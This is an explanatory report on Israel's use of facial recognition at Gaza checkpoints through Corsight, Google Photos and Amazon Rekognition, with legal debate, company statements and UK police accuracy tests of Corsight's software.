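# Israel's facial recognition programme in Gaza: Corsight, Google Photos and the people it flagged

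## What the New York Times reported and how the programme worked

On 27 March 2024 the New York Times disclosed that Israeli military intelligence was scanning the faces of Palestinians in the Gaza Strip, cataloguing them and checking them against pictures of wanted people. Sheera Frenkel wrote in *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* that the programme had started in late 2023, during the war that followed Hamas's 7 October attack on Israel. The military had neither sought consent nor announced the programme. It used software from Corsight, a private company based in Tel Aviv, and Google Photos, Google's free service for storing and sharing pictures. Frenkel reported that the programme had picked out hundreds of Palestinians, including the poet Mosab Abu Toha, whom soldiers detained at a checkpoint and later released.

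Most of what outsiders know about the inside of the programme comes from this one article and the unnamed Israelis who spoke to Frenkel.

### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition software turns a face in an image into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for other faces. A detector first finds the face, and the software usually rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network then converts it into the list, which often contains several hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on large collections of labelled photographs until it produces nearly the same list for two pictures of the same person and very different lists for pictures of different people. No single number represents a feature such as the width of the nose or the position of the eyes, so the software compares faces only by the distance between their lists.

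To look for wanted people, the software compares each new face with every face on a watchlist, the stored set of faces of people whom the operator is seeking. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b*:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result, called the similarity score, is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. It measures how alike two faces are to the network. It does not establish that the two pictures show the same person, or give the probability that they do. The system raises an alert when the score for a face on the watchlist passes a threshold that the operator chooses.

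A low threshold produces more false matches, in which the system takes one person for another, while a high one produces more missed matches, in which a person on the watchlist walks past without an alert. A blurred or half-covered face gives the network less information, so the scores for two pictures of the same person drop towards the scores for pictures of different people, and at some point no threshold separates the two groups well.

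The comparison also cannot show whether someone belongs on the watchlist. Emelie Andersin, a legal researcher at Leiden University, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that such systems can establish who a person is, but not whether the law of war protects that person as a civilian. If the military wrongly lists an innocent man, a camera can still recognise him correctly, and better matching would only find him faster.

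### From the West Bank to the Gaza checkpoints

Israel had used facial recognition on Palestinians before the war, though not in Gaza. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), which draws on fieldwork in Hebron and East Jerusalem in 2022 and on testimony from soldiers, describes several military systems in the West Bank. Soldiers in Hebron have used Blue Wolf, a phone app, to photograph Palestinians since 2020. The app ranks units by the number of pictures they take. Red Wolf, which runs at checkpoints in the city, scans the face of each Palestinian who comes through, checks it against a database and adds it if it is new. According to Amnesty, a person with no entry is not allowed through. Amnesty sees strong evidence that both systems connect to Wolf Pack, a database of Palestinians' homes, relatives and status with the security services.

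Israel had withdrawn from Gaza in 2005 and had no facial recognition there. Intelligence officers told Frenkel they had watched Hamas by tapping phone lines, interrogating prisoners, collecting drone footage, getting into private social media accounts and hacking telecommunications systems. After 7 October, Unit 8200, the military's signals and cyber-intelligence unit, went back to this material to find out who had crossed the border. Its officers also searched footage from security cameras and videos that Hamas had uploaded. One officer said the unit had orders to draw up a "hit list" of the Hamas members who took part in the attack.

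The military then brought in Corsight, presumably because footage of an attack shows many people but identifies few of them. The company sells its software for use on such footage. It says on its website that the software works when less than half of a face is visible, and its president, Robert Watts, wrote on LinkedIn in March 2024 that it could cope with steep angles, darkness and poor images, even from drones.

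Unit 8200 had a worse experience with the software, by one officer's account. It often missed matches when footage was grainy or something hid part of the face. The military also tried it on the bodies of Israelis killed on 7 October, but it did not always recognise those with facial injuries. The officer also described false matches, in which the system wrongly identified someone as connected to Hamas.

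In Gaza, the military first used the technology to look for Israelis whom Hamas had taken hostage. After the ground offensive began, it increasingly used it to find anyone with ties to Hamas or other armed groups. The army gave soldiers entering the Strip cameras with the software and set up checkpoints with face-scanning cameras on the main roads Palestinians were using to flee the fighting. The search for hostages continued, and officers named both searches as goals of the programme.

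The two goals require very different watchlists. The hostages were a closed group, which Israeli authorities put at 237 in mid-November 2023, according to *Hostilities in the Gaza Strip and Israel* (2023) by the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA. Their families could supply good photographs, and a passer-by mistaken for a hostage would face little more than a second look. A list of everyone with ties to an armed group has no clear limit. One officer told Frenkel that the guidelines on whom to stop were intentionally broad, and a person flagged for such ties could be held for interrogation.

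### What Google Photos added

The officers turned to Google Photos to make up for what Corsight's software could not do. They uploaded a database of known people and used the service's photo search to identify people in other images. Frenkel does not describe the steps, but they can easily be inferred from how the consumer product works. Google Photos groups the pictures in an account by face. The user can name a group, and searching for that name brings up every picture in which the software has found that face. An officer who had uploaded a labelled portrait of a wanted man could add stills from a drone or a checkpoint camera and see whether the software placed any of them in the man's group.

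On this reading, the names come entirely from the officers' own database, and Google does the grouping. The officers' account is therefore compatible with the company's reply to the Times that the product does not provide identities for unknown people.

One officer said that Google was better than other technology at matching faces when only a small part was visible, but the military kept Corsight because it could customise the software. The officers did not explain what they customised, but it may have included features that Google Photos, a consumer photo album, lacks. Google Photos does not show users a similarity score, let them set a threshold, or monitor a live camera and alert them when a listed person walks by, and a checkpoint needs most of these features.

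Corsight's software probably did the live scanning while officers used Google Photos to search stored images, but Frenkel does not divide the work this way. She writes only that the two tools together let Israel pick faces out of crowds and grainy drone footage. The article does not tie any individual alert, including Abu Toha's, to either tool, so readers cannot tell from it which product was responsible for a particular error.

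### Who stands behind each claim

Frenkel granted her Israeli sources anonymity, and she usually indicates how many of them support a given statement. The numbers vary a good deal.

| Claim | Sources in the article |
| --- | --- |
| Military intelligence, including Unit 8200, runs the programme with Corsight's technology and Google Photos | Four intelligence officers |
| The military brought in Corsight to create the programme | Three intelligence officers |
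| Officers used Google Photos to supplement Corsight | Three intelligence officers |
| Cameras scanned Abu Toha's face, and software found him on a wanted list | Three intelligence officials |
| The programme collects faces without knowledge or consent | Intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers, no number |
| The search for hostages came first, the wider search later | "The intelligence officials", no number |
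| Unit 8200 had orders to make a "hit list" | One officer |
| Corsight's software failed on grainy or obscured faces and produced false matches | One officer |
| The technology at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants | One officer |
| Google's matching was superior | One officer |
| The guidelines on whom to stop were intentionally broad | One officer |
| The programme has picked out hundreds of people | No separate attribution |

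These figures cannot be added to get the total number of people, because the three who described the use of Google Photos may well be among the four who named both products, and the single officer in one row may be the same officer as in the next. Frenkel gives no total.

The best-supported details in the story are the identities of the tools and the unit. The statements about errors have the weakest support, because each rests on one person and none includes a rate or even a rough count. That doesn't make them doubtful, since any facial recognition system makes false matches, but readers can't tell from the article whether these were rare or routine.

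Three of the people with knowledge of the programme said they spoke because they thought it misused Israel's time and resources. People with that grievance have a motive to dwell on how badly the software performed, but no obvious motive to exaggerate the harm to Palestinians. Frenkel cites no internal documents that would settle the matter, and the army declined to discuss its activity in Gaza.

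### Evidence from outside the article

Displaced Palestinians described face scans four months before the Times published its report, so their accounts could not have been based on it. On 15 November 2023 OCHA relayed reports people had made the day before about the "corridor" on Salah ad-Din Road, the highway that the army opened for some hours each day to those leaving the north. They said that the army had set up an unstaffed checkpoint and directed people through it from a distance, and that people had to show identity cards and undergo "what appears to be a facial recognition scan". Three days later OCHA attributed the account to its own interviews. In its note of 23 November, which Andersin quotes, OCHA added that its monitors had seen more people detained that day than on earlier days, including women.

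The three updates use almost the same wording, so it is better to treat them as one repeated observation. OCHA wrote only that a surveillance system "is thought to be installed", and it named no software. The dates still help show when the programme began, which some retellings get wrong. Frenkel wrote "late last year" in March 2024, meaning late 2023, and OCHA reported an apparent scan on the evacuation road by 14 November, five days before soldiers stopped Abu Toha.

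Anyone who can read an identity card can look up a file by name or number, without face matching. Abu Toha said he had shown no identification before soldiers called out his full name. His statement is therefore stronger evidence of face matching than the scans are, though it is only one man's account.

OCHA estimated that about 10,000 people moved south on 18 November alone. If the cameras scanned most of them, the "hundreds" whom the programme had picked out by the following March were a small fraction of the faces it scanned.

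Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, identified permanent and temporary checkpoints in Gaza with remotely controlled biometric cameras, as Andersin reports for the Lieber Institute. That fits the unstaffed structures in OCHA's notes. In November 2026 the Guardian, citing leaked documents and military sources, reported that the army had sent 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud for facial recognition in early 2024, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. Ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026) adds that some of the photographs came from Gaza checkpoints early in the war.

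A year after the first scans, people driven out of the Jabalia refugee camp in northern Gaza gave more detailed accounts to Tareq Hajjaj, who interviewed them for Mondoweiss, a news site openly critical of Israeli policy. Ishaaq al-Daour, 32, said soldiers stormed the school where he was sheltering on 20 October 2024 and put the men in a ditch. The soldiers called them out one at a time to stand before a camera for at least three minutes, then recited each man's name, age, work and family members. Hiba al-Fram said everyone queued holding up an identity card, then had their face or eye scanned for three to five minutes. She saw soldiers arrest two women after their scans. Abdul Karim al-Zuwaidi, a journalist, heard soldiers reading personal details aloud from their screens, though he did not see the screens.

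Hajjaj could not verify what the cameras were. The scans were oddly long, since software needs a few seconds at most to compare a face with even a large database. The soldiers may have spent the time reading files or recording new faces from several angles. Here too, they could have got names from the cards. The witnesses agree that there was a camera, a database and a decision about each person within minutes. Nobody outside the military has established whether the system was Corsight, Google, one of the West Bank systems or something else.

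In 2025 a similar claim arose about the food distribution sites of the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a US organisation with Israeli backing. An American guard there told the Associated Press (*U.S. contractors say their colleagues are firing live ammo*, 2025) that some cameras ran facial recognition, and that the name and age of a person of interest appeared on a screen in a control room where American analysts sat with Israeli soldiers. He said staff also photographed anyone who looked "out of place" and added the pictures to the database. The reporters saw video streams labelled "analytics", which the guard said were the ones using facial recognition, and an internal report about a card with photographs of persons of interest, but they could not verify the rest of his account. Safe Reach Solutions, the logistics company that ran the sites, said it had never used biometrics, and an Israeli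 security official said the army neither developed nor operated screening systems inside the sites.

When the Rafah crossing to Egypt reopened in February 2026, the announced procedure included face checks. JNS reported that Israeli officers in a remote control room would use facial recognition to confirm that people leaving Gaza were on lists approved in advance, and The Jewish Chronicle repeated the claim. Ynet's *Rebuilt but not manned* (2026) refers only to monitoring by "technological means" from a post about 300 metres away. Returning residents also undergo facial recognition checks, according to an account that Jews for Justice for Palestinians republished as *Militias, interrogations and threats*. Errors have the opposite effect at Rafah because a match with the list lets a traveller through. A missed match can strand a patient who has permission to leave, and a false match can let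 out someone who isn't on the list.

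## What the military, its critics and the companies say

### The military's case

The Israeli military has said very little about the programme. A spokesman told Frenkel that the army's security and intelligence work was necessary, and that it made "significant efforts to minimize harm" to people who were not involved. He would not comment on activity in Gaza or on intelligence capabilities, which an army has an obvious reason to keep secret. Nobody can test the claim about minimizing harm, because the statement doesn't mention any particular safeguard, such as a second check on each alert.

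A fuller defence of face scanning in war has to come from people who were not speaking for Israel. Leah West, a lawyer and academic who served in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 as a Canadian Army operations officer, wrote the Lieber Institute's *Privacy vs. Precaution in Future Armed Conflict* (2022). It predates the Gaza war and concerns armed conflict in general. Fighters in Afghanistan could go months without picking up a weapon and dealt openly with coalition troops, so soldiers found it very hard to tell friend from enemy. The Lieber Institute's *Biometrics on the Battlefield* (2020) points out that armed groups often depend on this anonymity and that biometrics can take it away.

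West argues that an army that owns facial recognition may be legally required to use it wherever it makes military sense and will reduce harm to civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian, and what is feasible depends on the equipment an army has. Israel has not joined the treaty, but Zwanenburg (2026), in *Legal Issues Arising from the Military Use of AI-Supported Biometrics*, notes that the article's general duty of "constant care" for civilians is considered customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed.

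The argument for using facial recognition in Gaza would be roughly that Hamas fighters could leave the north among the thousands of displaced people on Salah ad-Din Road. Soldiers who could not identify them would have to let everyone through or hold every man of fighting age, but with a camera and a good watchlist they could let nearly everyone pass. Using it to search for hostages is even easier to justify, because a hostage in the crowd would want to be recognised.

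In the nearest published parallel, Juan Espindola, a researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, defends using facial recognition to expose Russian infiltrators among displaced Ukrainians, according to Biometric Update's *Can facial recognition be justified for espionage in war?* He finds a plausible case for it where it prevents harm, but thinks that whether the benefits outweigh the risks after the war depends on the context. The parallel is imperfect because Ukraine was screening its own citizens, unlike Israel, which was screening Palestinians in Gaza.

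The duty to verify in Article 57 applies to attacks, but a checkpoint alert leads to a detention. The last sentence of Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which West also quotes, is a better legal basis for a checkpoint. It lets the parties take "such measures of control and security" towards civilians as the war makes necessary. The practical argument depends on the watchlist being mostly fighters, which is doubtful because the guidelines on whom to stop were intentionally broad.

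West argues that a state owes civilians more privacy as its control over an area grows and the violence falls, so it would breach human rights law to introduce facial recognition at the height of a war and then keep or expand it as the fighting eases. She wants armies to decide certain matters before they deploy such a system, such as how they will correct false matches, who can see the data and what will happen to it after the war. The spokesman's statement to the Times covers none of this.

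### The officers' complaint

The three insiders who told Frenkel that the programme misused time and resources were objecting to its inefficiency. Better software or a shorter watchlist could satisfy someone with that complaint, who need not object, as rights groups do, to scanning civilians without their consent. A false match is a problem on both counts, because it wastes an interrogator's day and deprives an innocent person of his liberty. Accurate scanning of a whole population would resolve much of the insiders' complaint, but most of the rights groups' objections would remain.

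### Rights groups and lawyers

Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, told Frenkel that the technology could lead to "a complete dehumanization of Palestinians", in which soldiers no longer saw them as individuals. He also thought soldiers were unlikely to question the software when it identified someone as a militant, even though it makes mistakes.

His second point is a prediction about how soldiers behave, and Frenkel quotes no soldier on how he handled an alert. The prediction is consistent with automation bias, the known tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Emelie Andersin, whose article for the Lieber Institute gives the most detailed legal case against the programme, adds that a misleadingly high confidence figure can make a commander less likely to reject a recommendation. A similarity score could have the same effect on a soldier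 who mistakes it for the probability that he has the right man. The best reply is that interrogation follows the alert and gives the army a chance to discover its error, which an air strike does not, though by then the person detained has already suffered much of the harm.

In The Intercept's *Google Won’t Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software*, Anna Bacciarelli, associate tech director at Human Rights Watch, raised human rights objections that do not depend on the error rate. She said that this type of surveillance undermines the rights to privacy, non-discrimination, expression and assembly.

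Human rights law still applies in wartime. Zwanenburg notes that the International Court of Justice repeated this in its July 2024 advisory opinion on Israel's conduct in the occupied Palestinian territory. Lawyers disagree about how far the law binds an army abroad, but there is broad support for applying it to people or areas under a state's effective control. By that test, someone standing in a checkpoint lane under soldiers' orders has a strong claim to protection, stronger than that of someone filmed by a drone over a contested district.

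Even where the right to privacy applies, the main treaty bars only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference. Zwanenburg's tests include whether a law authorises the collection, whether the army needs it for its purpose and whether something less intrusive would do. He also doubts that civilians can freely consent to a scan by an army, because of the imbalance of power between them, for instance when people must accept a scan to receive aid. Asking permission at the checkpoints would therefore probably not have produced valid consent.

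Andersin argues mainly from the law of war. Her most original claim is that the scans may have broken Article 31 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, and it has four steps:

1. Article 31 forbids "physical or moral coercion" of protected civilians, in particular to obtain information from them.
2. Biometric data may count as information.
3. People on the evacuation road had no real choice about giving it. Soldiers reportedly used gunfire to move them through the checkpoints, and the Red Cross commentary on the article covers pressure that is "direct or indirect, obvious or hidden".
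4. There is an exception for necessary evacuation measures, but the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and UN experts considered Israel's evacuation order of 13 October 2023 unlawful.

The second step is the weakest, and Andersin herself states it conditionally. Article 31 most naturally describes interrogation, in which someone forces a person to tell what he knows, whereas a face is visible to anyone who looks. The argument works well for the checkpoint that displaced people described to OCHA, where soldiers directed them to be scanned. It is harder to apply to people who, like Abu Toha, did not know that a camera was recording their faces, although soldiers had still forced them to pass it.

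Article 27 fits covert scanning better. It entitles civilians to "respect for their persons" and their honour, and Andersin argues that this should include some protection of their data. She points to the 2020 Red Cross commentary on the similar rule for prisoners of war, which mentions new surveillance technology. But she does not discuss the article's last sentence, which allows measures of control and security. If both readings are right, the legality of the scans depends on whether it was necessary to scan everyone on the road. Judging that would require figures the army has not published, such as how many of the people it stopped turned out to be fighters.

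Andersin also cites the principle of distinction, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from military targets and attack only military targets. Facial recognition can wrongly match a civilian to a known militant, especially in poor light, when the person is moving or when the camera angle is odd. The mistake could be fatal if the match reached a targeting system. Much of her article concerns one such system, Lavender, which reportedly scored Palestinians on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and recommended people for air strikes. She raises the link between Lavender and facial recognition only as a possibility, so her points about Lavender's errors do not necessarily apply to the checkpoint cameras.

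The law on military biometrics is unsettled, and no treaty specifically regulates the field. In *Military Use of Biometrics Series*, the introduction to the set of posts that includes Andersin's, Zwanenburg writes that the posts suggest approaches but "do not offer definitive answers".

### Corsight and Google

Corsight declined to comment to the trade publication Biometric Update. Its article *Wars prompt questions for facial recognition providers, and obscure the answers* asked whether Israel had contracted the company to find hostages or militants, and whether the software or "terrified neighbors" had misidentified people. Corsight has a commercial interest in the answer to the second question. If informers put innocent people on the watchlist, the software may have matched their faces correctly. Corsight could say so in its own defence, but only by confirming how its customer was using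 the product.

Google replied, but only about what its product does. Its spokesman Joshua Cruz told The Intercept that Google Photos groups similar faces "so you can label people to easily find old photos", and repeated that it does not identify unknown people. That fits the officers' account, in which they supplied the names themselves. The feature Cruz described would work as well for an intelligence unit with labelled portraits of wanted men as for a family with a photo album.

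Under the heading "Dangerous and Illegal Activities", Google's rules for Photos barred people from using the service to "promote" anything that causes "serious and immediate harm to people". The Intercept asked how the military's use of Photos to create a "hit list" was compatible with this rule. Cruz declined to answer and did not respond to several follow-up requests.

The question went a little further than the evidence. Frenkel's article mentions the order to make a "hit list" while describing how Unit 8200 went through old surveillance material and footage of the attack, and it does not say that Google Photos helped to produce the list. Google would have found a question about detentions harder to avoid. It could also argue that the rule does not apply, because the rule uses the word "promote" and an officer who searches a private album is not promoting anything in the ordinary sense.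 Bacciarelli acknowledged that much depends on how Google interprets its terms, but she still expected the company to act immediately to end the use of Photos in the system.

In April 2024, Google's AI Principles ruled out applications "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". A Google spokesperson had told Defense One in 2022 that the principles covered only "custom AI work", which would exclude a free service like Google Photos. Google removed its list of forbidden applications when it rewrote the principles in February 2025.

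Google also said it subscribed to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are more demanding on this point. Under them, companies should prevent or reduce harm directly linked to their products through business relationships, even if the companies did not contribute to it. Google could still argue that someone who opens a free account is hardly a business partner. That argument would be less convincing if applied to the Israeli military, which was already buying cloud computing and machine learning tools from Google under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract that Google shares with Amazon.

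Google employees in the campaign No Tech for Apartheid called on the company to stop the military from using the facial recognition in Photos. They also demanded that it drop Nimbus immediately and end all activity that supports the Israeli government and military. Cancelling Nimbus would not by itself stop officers from using Photos, because anyone can open an account. Google would have to find and close the officers' accounts, which might look much like those of other people with a lot of photographs.

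### The Amazon upload

On 16 November 2026, a Guardian report by Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham named a second American product, Amazon's image analysis service Rekognition. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, they alleged that a military department called Rolling Stone sent 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. In early 2024 the department reportedly notified Amazon of the upload, which would let it use Rekognition for a facial recognition project. Ynet adds that the department is named after a system the army uses as a central database on Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

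Ynet also points out that the Guardian did not publish the leaked documents behind its report. Ynet's own article is inconsistent about where the pictures came from. According to its subheading, some came from Gaza checkpoints, as the previous section reported, but according to its text, Davies and Abraham say this is unclear. The text is safer to rely on, because although Davies and Abraham report that the army photographed people at checkpoints, nobody has shown that those pictures were among the 3.5 million. That figure is also not the number of people in the database, which may hold many pictures of one person.

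An Amazon spokesperson told the Guardian that the company has no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud and does not discuss customers without their consent. The spokesperson also denied that soldiers had worked from Amazon's Tel Aviv offices, and said that customers regularly visit for briefings and meetings. The statement about visibility may well be accurate, since cloud companies commonly promise not to look at customers' data. But it doesn't address the allegation that the department itself told Amazon what the photographs were for, which Amazon could have known without seeing the files. The military would not discuss the matter with The Jerusalem Post, saying that it never talks about contracts or services that support its operations.

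The most detailed criticism of the report came from HonestReporting, a group that monitors the media for what it regards as bias against Israel. Truzman (2026), in *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool*, objects that the Guardian cited the Times's account of civilians wrongly flagged as militants, although that account concerned Corsight and Google Photos. He is right, and those errors should not count for or against Rekognition. Truzman also notes that the Guardian gave no information on how well Rekognition performed in the search for hostages. If some of the errors came from the watchlist, a different matching tool would have repeated them.

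Truzman also asks whether the army treated Rekognition's results as leads to verify or as sufficient grounds for detention. Amazon advises public safety users to set a high threshold for matches and to have a person review each result before anyone acts on it. Truzman's question is similar to Mahmoudi's worry about soldiers who do not question an alert. The army has not answered it for any of the three products.

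Accounts of the Guardian's report also disagree about whether the army used Rekognition on suspects. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army used it to identify both hostages and suspected terrorists. Truzman reads the report as linking Rekognition only to the hostages, and an unspecified "facial recognition technology" to the suspects. Hürriyet Daily News writes that "the technology" compared the photographs with military databases to flag suspected militants, which could mean Rekognition or another system. The use of Rekognition on suspects is therefore less certain than its use in looking for hostages.

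The upload is also relevant to whether the programme was a brief wartime experiment. Frenkel called it "expansive and experimental", and the leaked documents reportedly include facial recognition experiments with Amazon's technology. Israel was trying out tools from the first weeks of the war. Biometric Update reported that by October 2023 Israel was using both Amazon's Rekognition and Corsight to find missing people and identify the dead.

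The database behind the tools looks much more permanent. It covers the West Bank as well as Gaza and belongs to a standing department. The army could drop any one matching product and still have the photographs to use with the next. According to Truzman, the Guardian traced the department's transfers to Amazon's Israeli data centres through 2023, beginning months before the Hamas attack. He counts this in Israel's favour because it shows that the move to Amazon's cloud was not a response to the war.

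None of these accounts shows whether the army still used Rekognition after the first months of the war. If it has kept scanning faces in Gaza with any system since the ceasefire of October 2025, West's argument about the height of the fighting no longer applies. The face checks announced for the Rafah crossing in February 2026 would need a separate justification, and border control is a more ordinary one than finding fighters in a fleeing crowd.

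## How reliable the face matching is

Corsight says its software copes with half-hidden faces and poor images, even from drones, while the Israeli officer said it often missed such faces. Both may be right, because software that recognised only one half-covered face in three would work on such faces in a sense, but an intelligence unit could reasonably call it unreliable. Neither gave a rate, so nobody can test one statement against the other.

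Corsight did supply figures when Essex Police, in England, was choosing a supplier. Detective Superintendent Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, reports the company's account of two American tests in 2022. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran one, using a threshold at which software mistook one white man for another once in 1,000 comparisons. Corsight said its error rates for white women and for Black men and women were between 0.5 and 1.1 per 1,000 at that threshold, the smallest gap of any product tested. It also said its software identified 99.8% of people in the other test, run by the Department of Homeland Security. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, NIST held nothing to support the company's accuracy figures or its claim about bias. Even if the figures are correct, they don't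 show how well the software works on drone footage or half-covered faces.

### Thresholds and long watchlists

Better evidence comes from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, which tested Apollo 4, a version of the software, for the police. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives results as percentages of walks past the cameras, at several thresholds on Corsight's scale, which runs up to 100.

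| Threshold | Listed people recognised | Others falsely flagged, 180,000 images on the watchlist | False alerts counted | Rate projected for 18,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0 | below 1 in 20,000 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 eliminated every false match, but the software then missed listed people on 17% of their walks instead of 6%. The right threshold depends on what happens to someone wrongly flagged and on the harm a missed person might do. Essex Police uses 55. Its *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) records that Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, told the force that lowering it to 51 would add 1.7 percentage points to identifications and 0.23 points to false alarms.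 He thought that was not necessarily worth it. An army that mainly feared letting a fighter through might well choose a lower threshold.

A longer watchlist brings more false matches because the software compares each face with every entry, and each comparison is another chance to make a mistake. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is *p*, the list has *N* entries and the comparisons are independent, the chance that an unlisted passer-by sets off an alert is

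1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to *Np* when that product is small. At one error per 1,000 comparisons, the rate in the NIST test, a list of 1,000 faces would flag about 63% of unlisted passers-by. A live system therefore has to be far stricter. At threshold 55, Apollo 4 made roughly one false match per 100 million comparisons.

The laboratory used the same rule for the last column of the table. It ran the test only with 180,000 images and divided the result by ten, so the widely quoted false-match rate of 0.017% is a projection from a measured 0.17%. A false-match rate means little unless the length of the watchlist is also given. Essex Police, for example, says on its website that the likelihood of a false alert is below 0.2%, or fewer than one per 57,000 faces, but the first figure fits a watchlist of 180,000 images and the second fits one of 1,800.

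### What the laboratory did

The laboratory ran Apollo 4 on video that the police had recorded in 2022 at five real deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. The crowds included 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, who each walked past the cameras about ten times. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were custody-style portraits, evenly lit and taken on the same day as the walks. The laboratory added these portraits to a watchlist of about 180,000 police custody images to measure how often the software recognised the volunteers. It then removed the portraits and ran the video again to measure how often the software mistook a volunteer for someone else.

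Conditions were good for the software. All five days were bright and sunny, and the organisers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached, although some wore sunhats or sunglasses. The share of walks on which the software recognised them still varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. Corsight AI (2026) announced that the test confirmed "consistent results across diverse real-world use cases", but it covered only street cameras on five summer days.

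The false-match rate is based on very little data. The seven false alerts at threshold 55 came from three people, and the averages for each group imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. The software mistook her for someone else on about half of her walks. An innocent person who resembles someone on the list can therefore expect to set off alerts repeatedly if he has to pass several checkpoints, even if the average rate is low.

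At threshold 55, the software recognised Black men most often (94%) and white men least often (86%), but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. That setting produced too few false matches to compare groups. At threshold 40, with the 180,000-image list, the software falsely flagged Black women on 10.2% of their walks and white women on 0.24%.

### Actors in Chelmsford

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge ran a live test of the software for Essex Police. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

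It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. Jennings puts the gap between Black and white people at about 10 in every 100. Being recognised more often is a disadvantage only for wanted people on the list. False matches were very rare, but Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that four of the six people misidentified were Black, although Black people made up only about a quarter of the sample. The Cambridge researchers thought this unlikely to be chance alone, but called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive" (quoted in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*), which is fair with only six cases. Jennings's summary that there was no disparity in incorrect identification is too reassuring.

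The gap between 89% and 51% matters more for Gaza than the dispute over bias, and nobody has settled what caused it. The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public services in Essex, suggested that the force bring the two teams together to look for an explanation. The threshold cannot explain the gap, because both figures are for a threshold of 55. The length of the watchlist is unlikely to explain it, since the laboratory expected length to have hardly any effect on how often the software recognises listed people.

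The most likely reason the results differ is that the teams used different pictures. The laboratory used recordings from sunny summer days and two cameras covering the area, while the Cambridge team worked live in February with the cameras Essex used. The Cambridge team also studied the effect of partly covered faces. The software may also have changed, because Corsight altered the algorithm in response to the Cambridge findings. Both teams found an ethnic difference in the same direction, but the laboratory's sample may have been too small to establish it.

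For an operator, the Cambridge figure is probably the better guide to how the system will perform at a new site, because it includes failures that happen before an image reaches the software. It also makes the Israeli officer's complaint easier to believe. If police cameras in an English town missed half of the listed people, it would not be surprising if Unit 8200 often missed people in grainy footage.

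### Why Essex stopped and started again

Essex Police used the system 76 times between August 2024 and August 2025. Jennings counts 2,586,230 faces scanned, 350 correct alerts, 120 arrests and four false alerts. The force's website lists about 108,000 faces for the same deployments, but the larger number is more plausible because a single day in Southend accounted for 39,401.

On either count, false matches were rare. The totals don't include listed people who walked past without an alert, because the police had no way of knowing who they were. After the Southend deployment, officers ran the day's footage again with the threshold lowered from 55 to 40. The software flagged four more people. The officers thought these four looked like people on the watchlist but could not be certain.

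The false alerts themselves are instructive:

- In October 2024, someone had put a thumbnail on the watchlist instead of the original photograph.
- On 18 August 2025, the watchlist picture was a file of only 1.9 kilobytes, which the system should have rejected.
- On 23 August, the picture was reasonable and the two people looked very alike. The similarity score was 55.19, barely over the threshold.
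- On 26 August, the picture was a large file, but it showed a missing child in profile. The score was 75.46.

The website attributes all four cases to poor images, which doesn't fit the third well. The fourth is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a high threshold, because a side view produced a false match that even a threshold of 75 would have let through. With front-facing portraits, the laboratory saw no false alert above 61. If the Israeli military filled its watchlist with stills from security cameras or Hamas videos, it could not have relied on a high threshold to remove the errors.

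Corsight and the force responded by making the system reject more images. A watchlist face must now be at least 100 pixels wide, and a passing face at least 60 pixels, up from 50, for the software to attempt a match. These limits are sensible for a police van, where officers can wait for a pedestrian to come closer. But a drone operator who applied them would have to discard many of the distant faces that Corsight's president said the software could handle.

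Essex stopped using the system on 26 August 2025. Jennings links the pause to the three false alerts that month, but a police spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the force paused because the Cambridge study had found potential bias. Both could have contributed. When the force resumed in April 2026, it kept the threshold at 55, although the Cambridge researchers thought it could safely go lower. Over 22 deployments since then, the system has scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts with no false matches, according to a Corsight announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The force's own list of deployments also shows no incorrect alerts, though it records one "incorrect intervention" without explaining it.

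### From Essex to Gaza

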